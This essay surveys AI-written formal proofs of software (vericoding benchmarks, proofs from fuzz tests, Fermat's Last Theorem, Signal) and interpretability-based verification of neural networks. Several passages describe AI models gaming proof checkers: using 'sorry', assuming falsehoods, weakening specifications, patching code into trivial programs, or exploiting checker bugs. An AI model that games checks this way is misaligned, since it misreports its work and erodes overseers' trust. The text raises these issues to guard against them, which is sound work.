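In one task, the specification represents a whole number as a list of binary digits, lowest first, so that 1, 1 means 3. The model has to write a program that adds two such lists and prove that the result always has the right value. It might write the method children learn at school, adding digit by digit and carrying, and then try a proof by induction, assuming that the program adds shorter lists correctly to show that it also adds longer ones correctly. The checker would reject this proof in the case where both lists start with 1, because the program then has to add the remaining digits and a carry, while the assumption covers only additions without a carry.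 The error message would contain the unproved equation, with an extra 1 in it. The model would therefore prove the more general claim that, for any carry c, the program returns the sum of the two numbers plus c. The induction then works, and the original claim is the case c = 0.

The benchmark has 62 tasks about arithmetic on such lists. With ten attempts at each, the best model solved only 12.9% of them in Lean.

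Kleppmann argued in December 2025 that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because nonsense does no harm if the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. But a model can also try to pass the check without proving anything. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. In Dafny and Verus, two other languages for verified programs, a model can tell the checker to assume something false, from which anything can be proved. It could also weaken the specification until any program satisfies it. Bursuc and colleagues checked every answer for such tricks.

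The amount of human help AI needs to write proofs has fallen quickly. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an expert's surprise that Claude Code, then a new coding agent from Anthropic, could complete many complex proof steps alone. Claude Code still needed the expert to act as a "project manager". Some of the larger proofs of 2026 needed much less management.

### Scores on verified code

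Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and tested nine models on those that passed their quality checks. They also measured how well AI could verify existing programs. Their results date from September 2025:

| Tasks | What the AI had to supply | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Missing parts of the proof for an existing program | 89.2% | 96.8% |
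| Vericoding, Dafny | Program and proof | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Vericoding, Verus | Program and proof | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Vericoding, Lean | Program and proof | 17.9% | 26.8% |
| VERINA tasks in Lean | Program and proof | 15.3% | 25.4% |
| CLEVER tasks in Lean | Program and proof | 3.7% | 8.1% |

In his 2025 talk, Tegmark reported a rise from 68% to 96% on DafnyBench. The 68% is the score of one model from 2024, while the 96% pools the successes of several models from 2025. Comparing single models is fairer, and the best one from 2025 scored 89%, which is still fast progress for little more than a year.

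Dafny and Verus pass many routine steps to an SMT solver, while Lean leaves more of the proof to the model. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models did badly in Lean mainly because their Lean training had concentrated on mathematics. VERINA and CLEVER, two smaller benchmarks in the collection, are harder in their original form because they also require the AI to write the formal specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) adds Dalek Bench, which tests whether AI can complete and repair proofs in an existing Lean project, where one proof often depends on many others.

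The vericoding scores are weak evidence about large programs. Most tasks require a single function, the typical solution has fewer than 100 lines, and success became less common as solutions got longer. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations, so some models had proved something other than what was intended. The models tested are also more than a year old, and the proofs AI wrote in 2026 are much better evidence of what it can do now.

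### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The most extensive evidence about existing software comes from a study that Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, published in October 2026. They started from fuzz tests, short programs that send random data to a library to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source libraries. Developers had already written the tests, so nobody had to write a new specification.

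Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the method:

1. A compiler combines the library and its fuzz test into one program for RISC-V, an openly published processor design. It adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses and other undefined behaviour into crashes.
2. Software combines this program with Theorem's mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process, and automatically generates the theorem to prove. In essence, the theorem is that the fuzz test passes on every input smaller than 64 MB.
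3. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that instead.

Each theorem covers every possible input below 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, while an ordinary fuzz test can try billions of inputs.

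Claude produced proofs for 239 entry points (the functions where fuzz tests start) in 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. That averages about 750,000 lines per entry point.

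The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Others appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzz tests are unlikely to reach. Proving that a program never crashes requires accounting for every case, including those nobody would think to test.

Letting Claude patch the code gave it a new way to cheat, since a program that does nothing is easy to prove safe. The researchers therefore penalised patches, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited a log of all its changes.

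In a few cases, Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. Some fuzz tests check that a library can compress data and recover the original, so proving that these tests always pass also proves that the library can do this. Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its data format. In another experiment, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. The researchers then compared it with the standard interpreter on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences were known edge cases.

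The main study has substantial limits. Claude failed to prove some targets, and Anthropic has published their specifications so that others can try. The mathematical model of the program assumes a single thread (one sequence of instructions), a fixed amount of memory and hardware that works correctly. Each theorem also covers only what its fuzz test does, and Lim and colleagues found that the tests for 29 of the libraries use 22.1% of a library's functions on average.

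Most people also run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different version of the standard C library from the one in the study. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that the function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the optimised x86 version. Even a simple x86 program executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before it reaches its main part. Leip's team nevertheless used AI with expert guidance to prove a security property of a complete x86 program in Lean. Their theorem assumes a particular processor model and allows the program to crash while starting up.

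### Why cJSON needed 630,000 lines

cJSON is a small library that reads and writes JSON, a common format for exchanging data. In the October study, the proof for 391 lines of its C code takes up about 630,000 lines of Rocq. The ratio is

630,000 / 391 ≈ 1,600.

For comparison, seL4 has about 23 lines of proof per line of code, and Ebner's SafeJIT has about 75. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of 8 for CompCert, a verified C compiler.

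Most of the difference comes from what the proof covers. seL4's main proof covers C code, while the cJSON proof covers every machine instruction in the finished program. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. At that ratio, the cJSON program would have about 19,000 instructions, or nearly 50 for each of its 391 lines of C. A compiler would normally produce far fewer from the C code alone, so many of them must come from the added safety checks and the parts of the standard library that cJSON uses, such as memory allocation.

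Lim and colleagues list reusing proofs across shared code among the improvements still to make, so Claude may also have proved similar facts about this shared code repeatedly. Nobody intends to read these proofs, so there was also little reason to make them short.

The ratio also depends on dividing by 391 lines. Lim and colleagues count 4,002 lines in cJSON's core code, and its fuzz test uses only 6.5% of the library's functions, so the 391 lines are probably the ones the test reaches. Dividing by the whole library would give a ratio of about 160, but would include thousands of lines that the theorem doesn't cover.

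A high ratio was once almost the same as a high price, because a person had to write every line. That is no longer true, although long proofs still take computing time to write and check.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and Signal

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete version of the proof in Lean that Claude wrote in 11 days with limited human guidance. It is 13 million lines long, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. Anthropic later wrote, in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, that dozens of agents had done the work under one researcher.

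That is about 100,000 lines of Lean for every page of the original paper. Much of the length must come from results that Wiles could cite but the agents had to prove in Lean, unless someone had already done so. The four-colour theorem, a landmark for proof assistants in 2005, took about 60,000 lines of Rocq according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, so the Fermat proof is more than 200 times as long.

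Wiles had already published the main argument, so the agents' achievement was to fill in an enormous number of details and keep them consistent. Large software proofs require the same ability, which makes the Fermat proof relevant to Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast. But very few programs have a specification as short as that of Fermat's theorem, which fits on one line.

A much longer proof concerns Signal, the messaging app that Tegmark's foundation is also working on. In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) announced in *AlphaProof Code* that Google DeepMind's agents had proved security properties of Signal's reference code down to the machine instructions. One property is that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages, and another is that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft. The proofs have about 6.5 million lines of Lean,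 although the page description of DeepMind's own announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives the figure as "over three million". They rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions that people have to trust.

A human-guided agent wrote the specifications, and a team of other agents wrote the proofs without supervision. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks. To check that the theorems would rule out real mistakes, the team put two old bugs back into test versions of the program. Machine-checked proofs showed that each version violated one of the theorems.

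The proofs cover a small command-line program that sets up conversations between two people and exchanges messages, not all of Signal's code. They leave out key generation and assume that the underlying encryption methods are secure. Even so, they are much closer to what users want from Signal than a proof that it never crashes.

### Cost, upkeep and size

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. If a line of Rocq takes 15 tokens and the AI writes every line, writing the cJSON proof once takes about 9 million tokens. Failed drafts and rereading probably take many more. Lim and colleagues put reducing this cost first among the improvements the method needs before verification can become as routine as fuzzing. Running the checker on every draft can also be expensive. Bursuc and colleagues note that the company Harmonic used half a million CPUs to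 run Lean for its work on mathematical olympiad problems.

These costs are still small next to the 20 person-years that seL4 took, but they matter if the aim is to verify most of the world's software. At 33 lines of proof per instruction, a program with 10 million instructions would need 330 million lines, nearly twice the total in the October study.

Each new version of a program also needs a new proof. This is especially a problem for proofs about machine code, because even a new compiler can change the instructions throughout a program. With seL4, re-verifying one new feature took about a person-year. AI agents can now do much of this work. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes using them to verify parts of liblzma, a compression library in which an attacker hid malicious code in 2024. In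 1,595 sessions, agents wrote the proofs and updated them whenever people approved a change to the models or specifications. This is encouraging, but the changes came during a single project, and keeping proofs up to date through years of ordinary development would be a harder test.

Concurrency, in which several threads run at once and share memory, causes a different difficulty because the threads' steps can interleave in so many ways. Two threads with ten steps each have 184,756 possible interleavings, and three have about 5.6 trillion. Modern processors add to the difficulty because one core's changes to memory may reach another core in an unexpected order. The October study and Leip's project both avoided the problem by assuming a single thread.

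However, AI can write proofs about concurrency. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) describes a Rocq proof, written mostly by AI agents, about a processor design with any number of cores. The theorem is that the fast design, which executes instructions out of order, never does anything a simpler design would not allow. The agents found a mistake in the specification and proposed the right correction. They had a lot of human direction. People sketched each intended result, worked out a plan with an agent before it began, and reviewed about 500 lines of definitions by hand.

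For large systems, the main difficulty may be finding the right invariants. A typical fuzz test makes a fixed series of calls to a library, so the prover can follow them one by one. Lim and colleagues want theorems that cover every legitimate series of calls, however long. Suppose a library reads a file in pieces and remembers its position. The prover then has to show that the position never passes the end of the file, whatever the program has done before, and that every function preserves this invariant. A real library's invariants would also have to describe complicated structures in memory.

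Lim and colleagues have built such tests for the 29 libraries, covering 89.3% of their functions on average, and published them as challenges for AI provers. Ordinary testing with them has already revealed new bugs. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two widely used encryption libraries, because each has more than 2,000 functions and a test covering them would be too long for people to review properly. AI might prove the resulting theorem, but people could not be confident that it was the right theorem to prove.

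### Trust in the checker

Nobody will read 630,000 lines about cJSON, so people who rely on the proof have to trust Rocq's checker. Lim and colleagues add that users also have to trust the compiler that built the checker and the operating system and hardware it runs on. Proof checkers can have bugs, and one that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026 let a malicious program make Lean's checker accept a proof of any statement.

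An ordinary mistake is unlikely to trigger such a bug. The danger is greater if developers train an AI by rewarding every proof that the checker accepts, because this also rewards any trick that fools the checker. A malicious AI of the sort Tegmark and Omohundro worry about might deliberately look for such tricks.

A second checker written by different programmers protects well against accidents. If each checker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly accepting a certain false proof, and their errors are independent, both will accept it only once in a million. But an attacker who knows a different bug in each can exploit both with one file, as Ramana Kumar did with Lean's checker and nanoda. More checkers make such an attack harder, particularly if they share little code or design, but they don't justify multiplying the probabilities.

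Another advantage of proofs is that people can keep them and check them again later. If a false proof passed because of a bug in the checker, it should fail once someone fixes the bug. This works only if the proofs are available. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes and has invited others to verify them. Lim and colleagues found public proofs for 32 of the 123 libraries.

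The checker is probably not the weakest part of the trusted base. A suitable one has a few thousand lines, and many people use it for many different proofs. Signal's specifications and machine descriptions have 26,000 lines, many of them specific to that project. A second checker would also accept a correct proof based on a wrong description.

### Is the help too late?

Dickson expected AI to get better at finding proofs, but he thought that major help with models and specifications would come too late, probably only with superintelligence. This was too pessimistic for software, where AI has already given such help without superintelligence. Leip's team began in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had a working model of x86 programs under Linux and proofs that used it. DeepMind's agents helped to write the specifications for Signal, and agents found a mistake in the specification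 of the multicore processor. But these projects modelled only computers, so they don't show that AI can model Dickson's harder examples, a virus in a human body and the effects of a chatbot on its users.

He also has a point about timing, even for software. According to the opening of Anthropic's study, AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software. The ability to prove programs safe has therefore arrived at about the same time as the threat, and the October proofs cover only part of 123 libraries. Proofs of security could still spread quickly. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) thinks AI has already made formal verification mainstream, but is not very reassured to hear that someone has formally verified a system, because such systems can still have bugs.

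In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe an engineer at Anthropic who asked Claude to formalise a software toolkit and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome this as a way of finding bugs, but point out that it doesn't establish that the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions because proofs have become easier to produce. Dickson correctly predicted that these would be harder than the proofs, though he was wrong about how soon AI would start to help with them.

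## Can interpretability make neural networks provable?

The proofs that AI wrote in 2026 are about code. To prove much about a neural network, a prover first has to discover what the network's weights do. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithm a network computes, might help in two ways. Researchers could turn the algorithm into ordinary code, verify the code and run it instead of the network. Or they could keep the network and use their understanding of it to find a proof short enough to carry out. Both approaches have worked for very small networks, but nobody has managed either for a whole language model.

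Tegmark and Omohundro want code extracted from neural networks, and in 2023 they had some reasons for optimism. Interpretability researchers can read every weight and activation in a network, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain, and they can train simplified networks to experiment on. Speakers at an MIT conference that year reported that language models contain recurring circuits and that researchers could sometimes split the models into modules.

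### Is there a compact program to find?

Tegmark and Omohundro write that the black box "helps for learning, not for execution". This is true in a weak sense, because a trained network is already an ordinary program with an enormous table of weights. But a prover needs a program, preferably much shorter than that table, whose parts have separate purposes so that the proof can handle them one at a time.

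Whether such a program exists depends on what the network has learned. For example, a program that forms the past tense of English verbs can handle most of them with one line, "add -ed", but it also needs a list of irregular verbs because no rule turns "go" into "went". Much of what a language model has learned is closer to a list of individual cases than to a general rule.

A counting argument shows that unrelated facts cannot be compressed much. Suppose a network has learned the answers to n unrelated yes-or-no questions. There are 2^n possible lists of answers, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter than the list. So fewer than one list in a thousand can be produced by a program that saves more than ten bits. A program that stores as many unrelated facts as a language model therefore has to be very long. Its length alone would not prevent a proof, because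 an engineer can verify a database's lookup code without reading the database. But that proof would show only that the program returns what the database contains, and somebody would still have to check whether the contents are true.

Recognising a face or noticing sarcasm is a harder case. These skills seem to depend on many weak clues, and a program that combined them all might be about as long and as hard to follow as the network. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument shows that ordinary software could run just as fast on the same chips, but not that it would be any easier to understand. They also note that machine-learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code, which at least hints that no short program for these tasks exists.

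### From a network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried extraction on tasks for which a compact program certainly exists. Tegmark is one of the co-authors. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent neural networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry forward a set of numbers, called the hidden state, as their memory. It has four steps:

1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one that gets every test right.
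2. Simplify its weights. Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same thing, so MIPS converts the network into an equivalent one with simpler weights, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Record the hidden states and work out which bits or whole numbers they stand for. If a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, for example, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5, multiplied by 1.5 with 0.2 added.
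4. Write down tables that give the next state and the output for every combination of state and input. Then search for the simplest formulas that reproduce the tables, and put them into a Python loop.

When the task was to add two binary numbers, the network's hidden states fell into four clusters, which encoded two bits, the output digit and the carry. The resulting Python program used the method children learn at school. Michaud and colleagues then completed the route from trained network to verified code for this small task by proving by hand in Dafny that the program adds any binary numbers correctly, including those outside the test set.

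MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. The team had already discarded tasks that the networks could not learn perfectly, so the other 30 are all failures of extraction. The table groups most of the tasks by kind:

| Kind of task | Extracted | Not extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers digit by digit | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |
| Recalling or adding recent items | The number up to five steps back; sums of the last two to seven | |
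| Telling whether the count of 1s is odd | Last two bits, last three, all bits so far | Last four bits |
| Keeping a running total modulo a number | Modulo 3 | Modulo 4 to 8 |
| Comparing numbers | Whether the last two are equal | The largest, smallest or most common so far |
| Recognising patterns | | Palindromes, balanced parentheses |
| Simulating motion | Free motion, gravity, a spring | A magnetic field |

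The boundary doesn't follow what people find difficult. Nobody who could keep a total modulo 3 would be stuck at modulo 4.

Michaud and colleagues found two main causes of failure. In some networks, the hidden states almost formed neat clusters but were slightly noisy, so a few table entries were wrong and no simple formula fitted. A person could often still guess the formula from such a table, and better training might remove the noise. Other networks, including those that tracked the most common number, kept information in continuous quantities, but MIPS assumes a limited set of distinct states. The second cause is more worrying because a language model's internal state consists of thousands of continuous quantities.

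MIPS would also become very slow on bigger problems, because it tries every way of matching the clusters to patterns of bits. If the hidden states represent b bits, there are (2^b)! ways to do this, which is 24 for two bits and about 21 trillion for four.

Extracted code can also be as obscure as the network it came from. Without its simplification step, MIPS turned a network that adds the last five numbers into a program with starting values such as 198 and 483, in which most variables depend on several others. With that step, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both programs are short enough to verify, but a much longer program like the first would be little easier to verify than the network's weights.

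At the time, GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the tasks from examples alone, including 11 that MIPS could not solve. AI has since become so much better at writing code and proving it correct that extraction is hardly needed for a binary adder. Extraction would be most useful for skills that an AI has but cannot write down, but those skills are the least likely to have a compact program.

### What neural network verifiers prove

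If the code cannot be extracted, the proof has to be about the network itself. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a network follows a precise sequence of instructions, much as a program does, so formal verification is possible in principle. Researchers have built specialised tools for it, most of which do not involve working out the network's algorithm.

They most often prove a property called local robustness. Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph as a stop sign. It is locally robust if it gives the same label to every image in which each colour value differs from the original by at most a small amount, say 1/255 of the full range. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3^3072 possible images, a number with 1,466 digits.

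The main technique is bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates it with two neurons, and a slightly extended version of that example shows the three usual levels of effort. The inputs x and y each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes max(0, x + y) and the other computes max(0, x − y). The network outputs their sum, and the goal is to prove that this sum never exceeds 2.5.

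1. **Intervals.** Both x + y and x − y lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron outputs at most 2 and the sum is at most 4. That proves too little. The calculation has lost track of the fact that a y that raises one neuron lowers the other.
2. **Straight lines.** For any s between −2 and 2, max(0, s) is never above (s + 2)/2. The neurons are therefore at most (x + y + 2)/2 and (x − y + 2)/2. In the sum of these two expressions y cancels and leaves x + 2, which is at most 3. This is closer, but still above 2.5.
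3. **Cases.** If both neurons are above zero, the output is 2x, which is at most 2. If only one is, the output is either x + y or x − y, which is also at most 2. If neither is, the output is 0. So it never exceeds 2, and the property holds.

Bounds computed from intervals or lines never certify a false property, but they often fail to certify a true one. Splitting into cases always gives an answer eventually, although each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers use the faster interval and line bounds to rule out most cases without examining them, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

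Progress has still been considerable. One standard test uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified them, some properties took days to check and some checks never finished. At the 2026 verification competition, the tools had 116 seconds for each property. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main part of the competition, 1,982 with a proof and the rest with a counterexample, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

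The largest network entered was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its size overstates the difficulty of some of its verification problems, which allow changes to only a single pixel. The competition's two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had only about 70,000 parameters each. A language model with 70 billion would be a million times larger. To make the transformers manageable, the team that proposed them reduced the number of layers and attention heads and replaced one component with a simpler one. The resulting networks classify about 60% of images correctly.

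Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. One team's image classifiers were trained specifically so that proofs about them would succeed. One of these classified 84% of test images correctly, and the verifier could guarantee 66% of the test images against changes of 2/255. For changes of 8/255, a classifier of the same design got 57% right, and the verifier could guarantee 35%.

The verifiers also make mistakes. They are large programs that announce a verdict, and most do not produce a proof that a small checker could confirm. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from one of the better tools. They hope eventually to require proofs. Rounding is a further problem, as Hatfield-Dodds warned. In borderline cases, a counterexample can appear or disappear depending on how the computer rounds. (The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a "vibe-coded" tool, meaning that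 AI wrote its code. It had no wrong answers.)

Language models are harder to verify than image models because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, such as 1/255 of a pixel's range, so a sentence has no obvious neighbours. Errors in the bounds also build up so much across a transformer's attention layers that the final bounds are almost uninformative, according to *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026).

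One of the competition's benchmarks avoids this problem by verifying only a tiny network with 128 hidden neurons, which decides whether someone is asking a chatbot if it is a robot. The designers generate paraphrases of a question, and a larger language model converts each one into a point described by 30 numbers. The verifier must prove that the tiny network answers correctly for every point in the smallest box that contains them all. The proof does not cover the larger model, and a paraphrase that was not generated may fall outside the box.

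*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) relates transformers to weighted automata, an older and better understood kind of mathematical machine, in the hope that tools for automata will also work on transformers. So far this has produced a statistical test of whether two models have nearly the same output distribution, which is useful but doesn't prove anything about either model.

### How understanding shortens a proof

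Local robustness concerns the surroundings of one input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted guarantees about a network's performance on all its inputs taken together. They choose a probability distribution over inputs and a way of scoring the outputs, and then prove that

average score ≥ b.

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, b is a lower bound on accuracy. A proof consists of a mathematical argument that a particular calculation never overestimates the accuracy, whatever the weights, followed by that calculation carried out for the network in question. Since the calculation is much longer than the argument, the number of arithmetic operations it takes is a fair measure of the proof's length.

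The task was to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The team trained 151 very small transformers, which were right 99.92% of the time on average. There are only 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so running a network on all of them is a feasible way to prove its exact accuracy. This method quickly becomes infeasible as the inputs get longer, since twenty numbers instead of four would give about 10^36 possible inputs.

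To do better, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks find the largest number. Attention determines how much each part of a transformer's input influences its output. In these networks, the attention a number gets grows by a factor of about 3.4 for every increase of 1 in the number, and the network then copies whatever it attends to. Even in an unfavourable case, such as an input of 30, 30, 30 and 31, the 31 gets about 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention, slightly more than the three 30s combined.

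Knowing how the parts of the network combine makes it possible to skip most inputs. If the network is right on certain simple inputs, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other value, then it must also be right on every more varied input built from those values. The proof therefore has to go through triples of numbers instead of every set of four. Still shorter proofs use the mechanism in full and go through only pairs. The team devised 102 strategies of different lengths, including these:

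| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2^47, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check triples of numbers | 2^25, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs of numbers | 2^21, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Check pairs, with a crude approximation of one part of the network | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

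The proof from triples is about four million times shorter than the exhaustive one, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. With even shorter proofs, the guarantee falls quickly. The cruder way of adding bounds weakens the guarantee so much for the same reason that intervals failed in the two-neuron example. It finds the worst case for two parts of the network separately, even if those worst cases require the same number to have two different values.

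Proofs that used more understanding of the network were shorter, and explanations that matched the network more closely gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade interpretability research. An explanation that sounds convincing but leaves out something important will produce a poor bound or a long proof. This way of grading explanations may be the most useful result of the work, since a wrong explanation can be hard to recognise.

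Most interpretability findings come from studying particular inputs and have no such guarantee. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to prove that a finding about one input also holds throughout a region around it, such as a set of paraphrases, and applies it to small language models.

### Small errors that nobody can explain

Gross and colleagues also found what they consider a key obstacle to larger proofs while working with the tiny transformers. No explanation fits a trained network exactly. After the researchers describe the main mechanism, some small, apparently random numbers are left over. These hardly affect what the network does, but a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way, unless that case can be ruled out.

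Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, and each step makes the result 1% too large or 1% too small. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the result is typically off by about 10%. In the worst case, every step makes the result too large, and the final result is 1.01^100, or about 2.7, times the correct value. With 1,000 steps, the typical error is about a third, and the worst-case result is about 21,000 times the correct value.

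Something similar happened in these networks, although they have only one layer. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. In their product, the pattern that makes larger numbers attract more attention is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern, so ignoring everything else does little harm. But when the team simplified each matrix before multiplying, to save work, and then assumed that the parts left out combined in the worst possible way, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

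The same thing happens to ordinary verifiers as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the careful bounds inside a network with interval arithmetic to divide the work between two chips. The results were almost identical to the original ones with two layers, but the bounds were off by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six.

Better interpretability would solve this if the errors always stayed small for some hidden reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no such reason, or at least none that people could state briefly. The errors in a large network may fail to accumulate simply because there are so many of them and they are unrelated. In that case, even a complete account of the algorithm would not yield a short proof.

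### Changing the network to suit the proof

Researchers can build a network that is easier to prove things about, instead of explaining an existing one. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) did this with a model about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. He used attention and neurons that a solver can represent as combinations of straight lines, then removed layer normalisation, a step that involves square roots and division. Removing it made the model only slightly worse at predicting text.

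Somani studied a single skill, closing a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. He replaced attention heads (the units that select which earlier words to draw on) with short, human-readable programs and adjusted the parts that use the programs' results. The verified circuit has only three connections. In checks that took 67 seconds, he proved that for 1,280 fixed prompts the circuit produces the right mark, that irrelevant changes to the prompt make no difference, that every connection is necessary, and that small disturbances to the numbers just before the output don't change the choice of mark.

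Somani notes that the proofs cover only a rebuilt model on those 1,280 prompts, and that they assume the next token is one of the two marks. Running a model on 1,280 prompts is a simple way to check whether it gets them right, so the proofs add most where they cover every disturbance up to a given size, in any direction.

Some of his other attempts failed. Circuits that he extracted from the model without rebuilding it were repeatedly almost right, but broke on inputs outside the data he had used to find them. Matching square and curly brackets requires essentially the same algorithm as matching quotation marks, yet the only exact circuit he could find for brackets used all 144 of the model's attention heads. In a much smaller model, he replaced an attention head with a program and then trained the rest of the model to restore performance. The model learned to do the task without using the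 program, so verifying the program alone would have given a correct proof about a part that no longer mattered. For the large model, he therefore froze everything except the parts that depend on the program, to prevent training from creating a new route around it.

Somani concludes that, at this scale, "we must build the object we can verify". This gives up some of the appeal of extraction. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that companies could train networks however they liked and recover the algorithm afterwards, but Somani's approach affects how people design and train the network.

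### Estimates in place of proofs

If the worst case is too pessimistic, researchers can stop asking for a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability and formal verification. It now looks for what it calls mechanistic estimates, which are predictions of how well a network will perform, deduced from its weights without running it on examples. Unlike a proof, an estimate may assume that whatever remains unexplained behaves like ordinary noise.

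ARC is interested in this partly because testing can miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it. An estimate based on the weights could in principle reveal the danger without anyone finding an input that triggers it.

ARC currently works on very small networks, such as those in its *AlgZoo* collection, which have between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. In one family, the task is to identify which number in a list is the second largest. For a 10-parameter network that takes lists of two numbers, ARC deduced from the weights that it errs on about one in 13,000 inputs, which matches the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by testing would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

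ARC also defines what it means to fully understand a network. The researchers measure, in bits, how surprising each fact about the weights used in the explanation is, then add up the results. For this network, checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights contributes 14 bits, and comparing certain coefficients contributes another 26. The network counts as fully understood if the total of about 40 bits is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. An explanation that merely lists every case fails this test, because the list would contain far more surprises than training could account for.

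ARC thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters. It has not yet managed this for one with 432, which picks the second largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. One of them tracks the largest number seen before the latest one. They learned enough from this to build a better network by hand, with 99% accuracy. But most of the other neurons have too many connections to separate out, and the small errors in the description grow as the neurons become more complicated. The team therefore understands a good method for the task but can't explain why this network is right as often as it is.

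Language models can easily do the tasks in the collection, so anyone who fully understood a language model could presumably understand these networks too. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such models as remarkably challenging to interpret completely.

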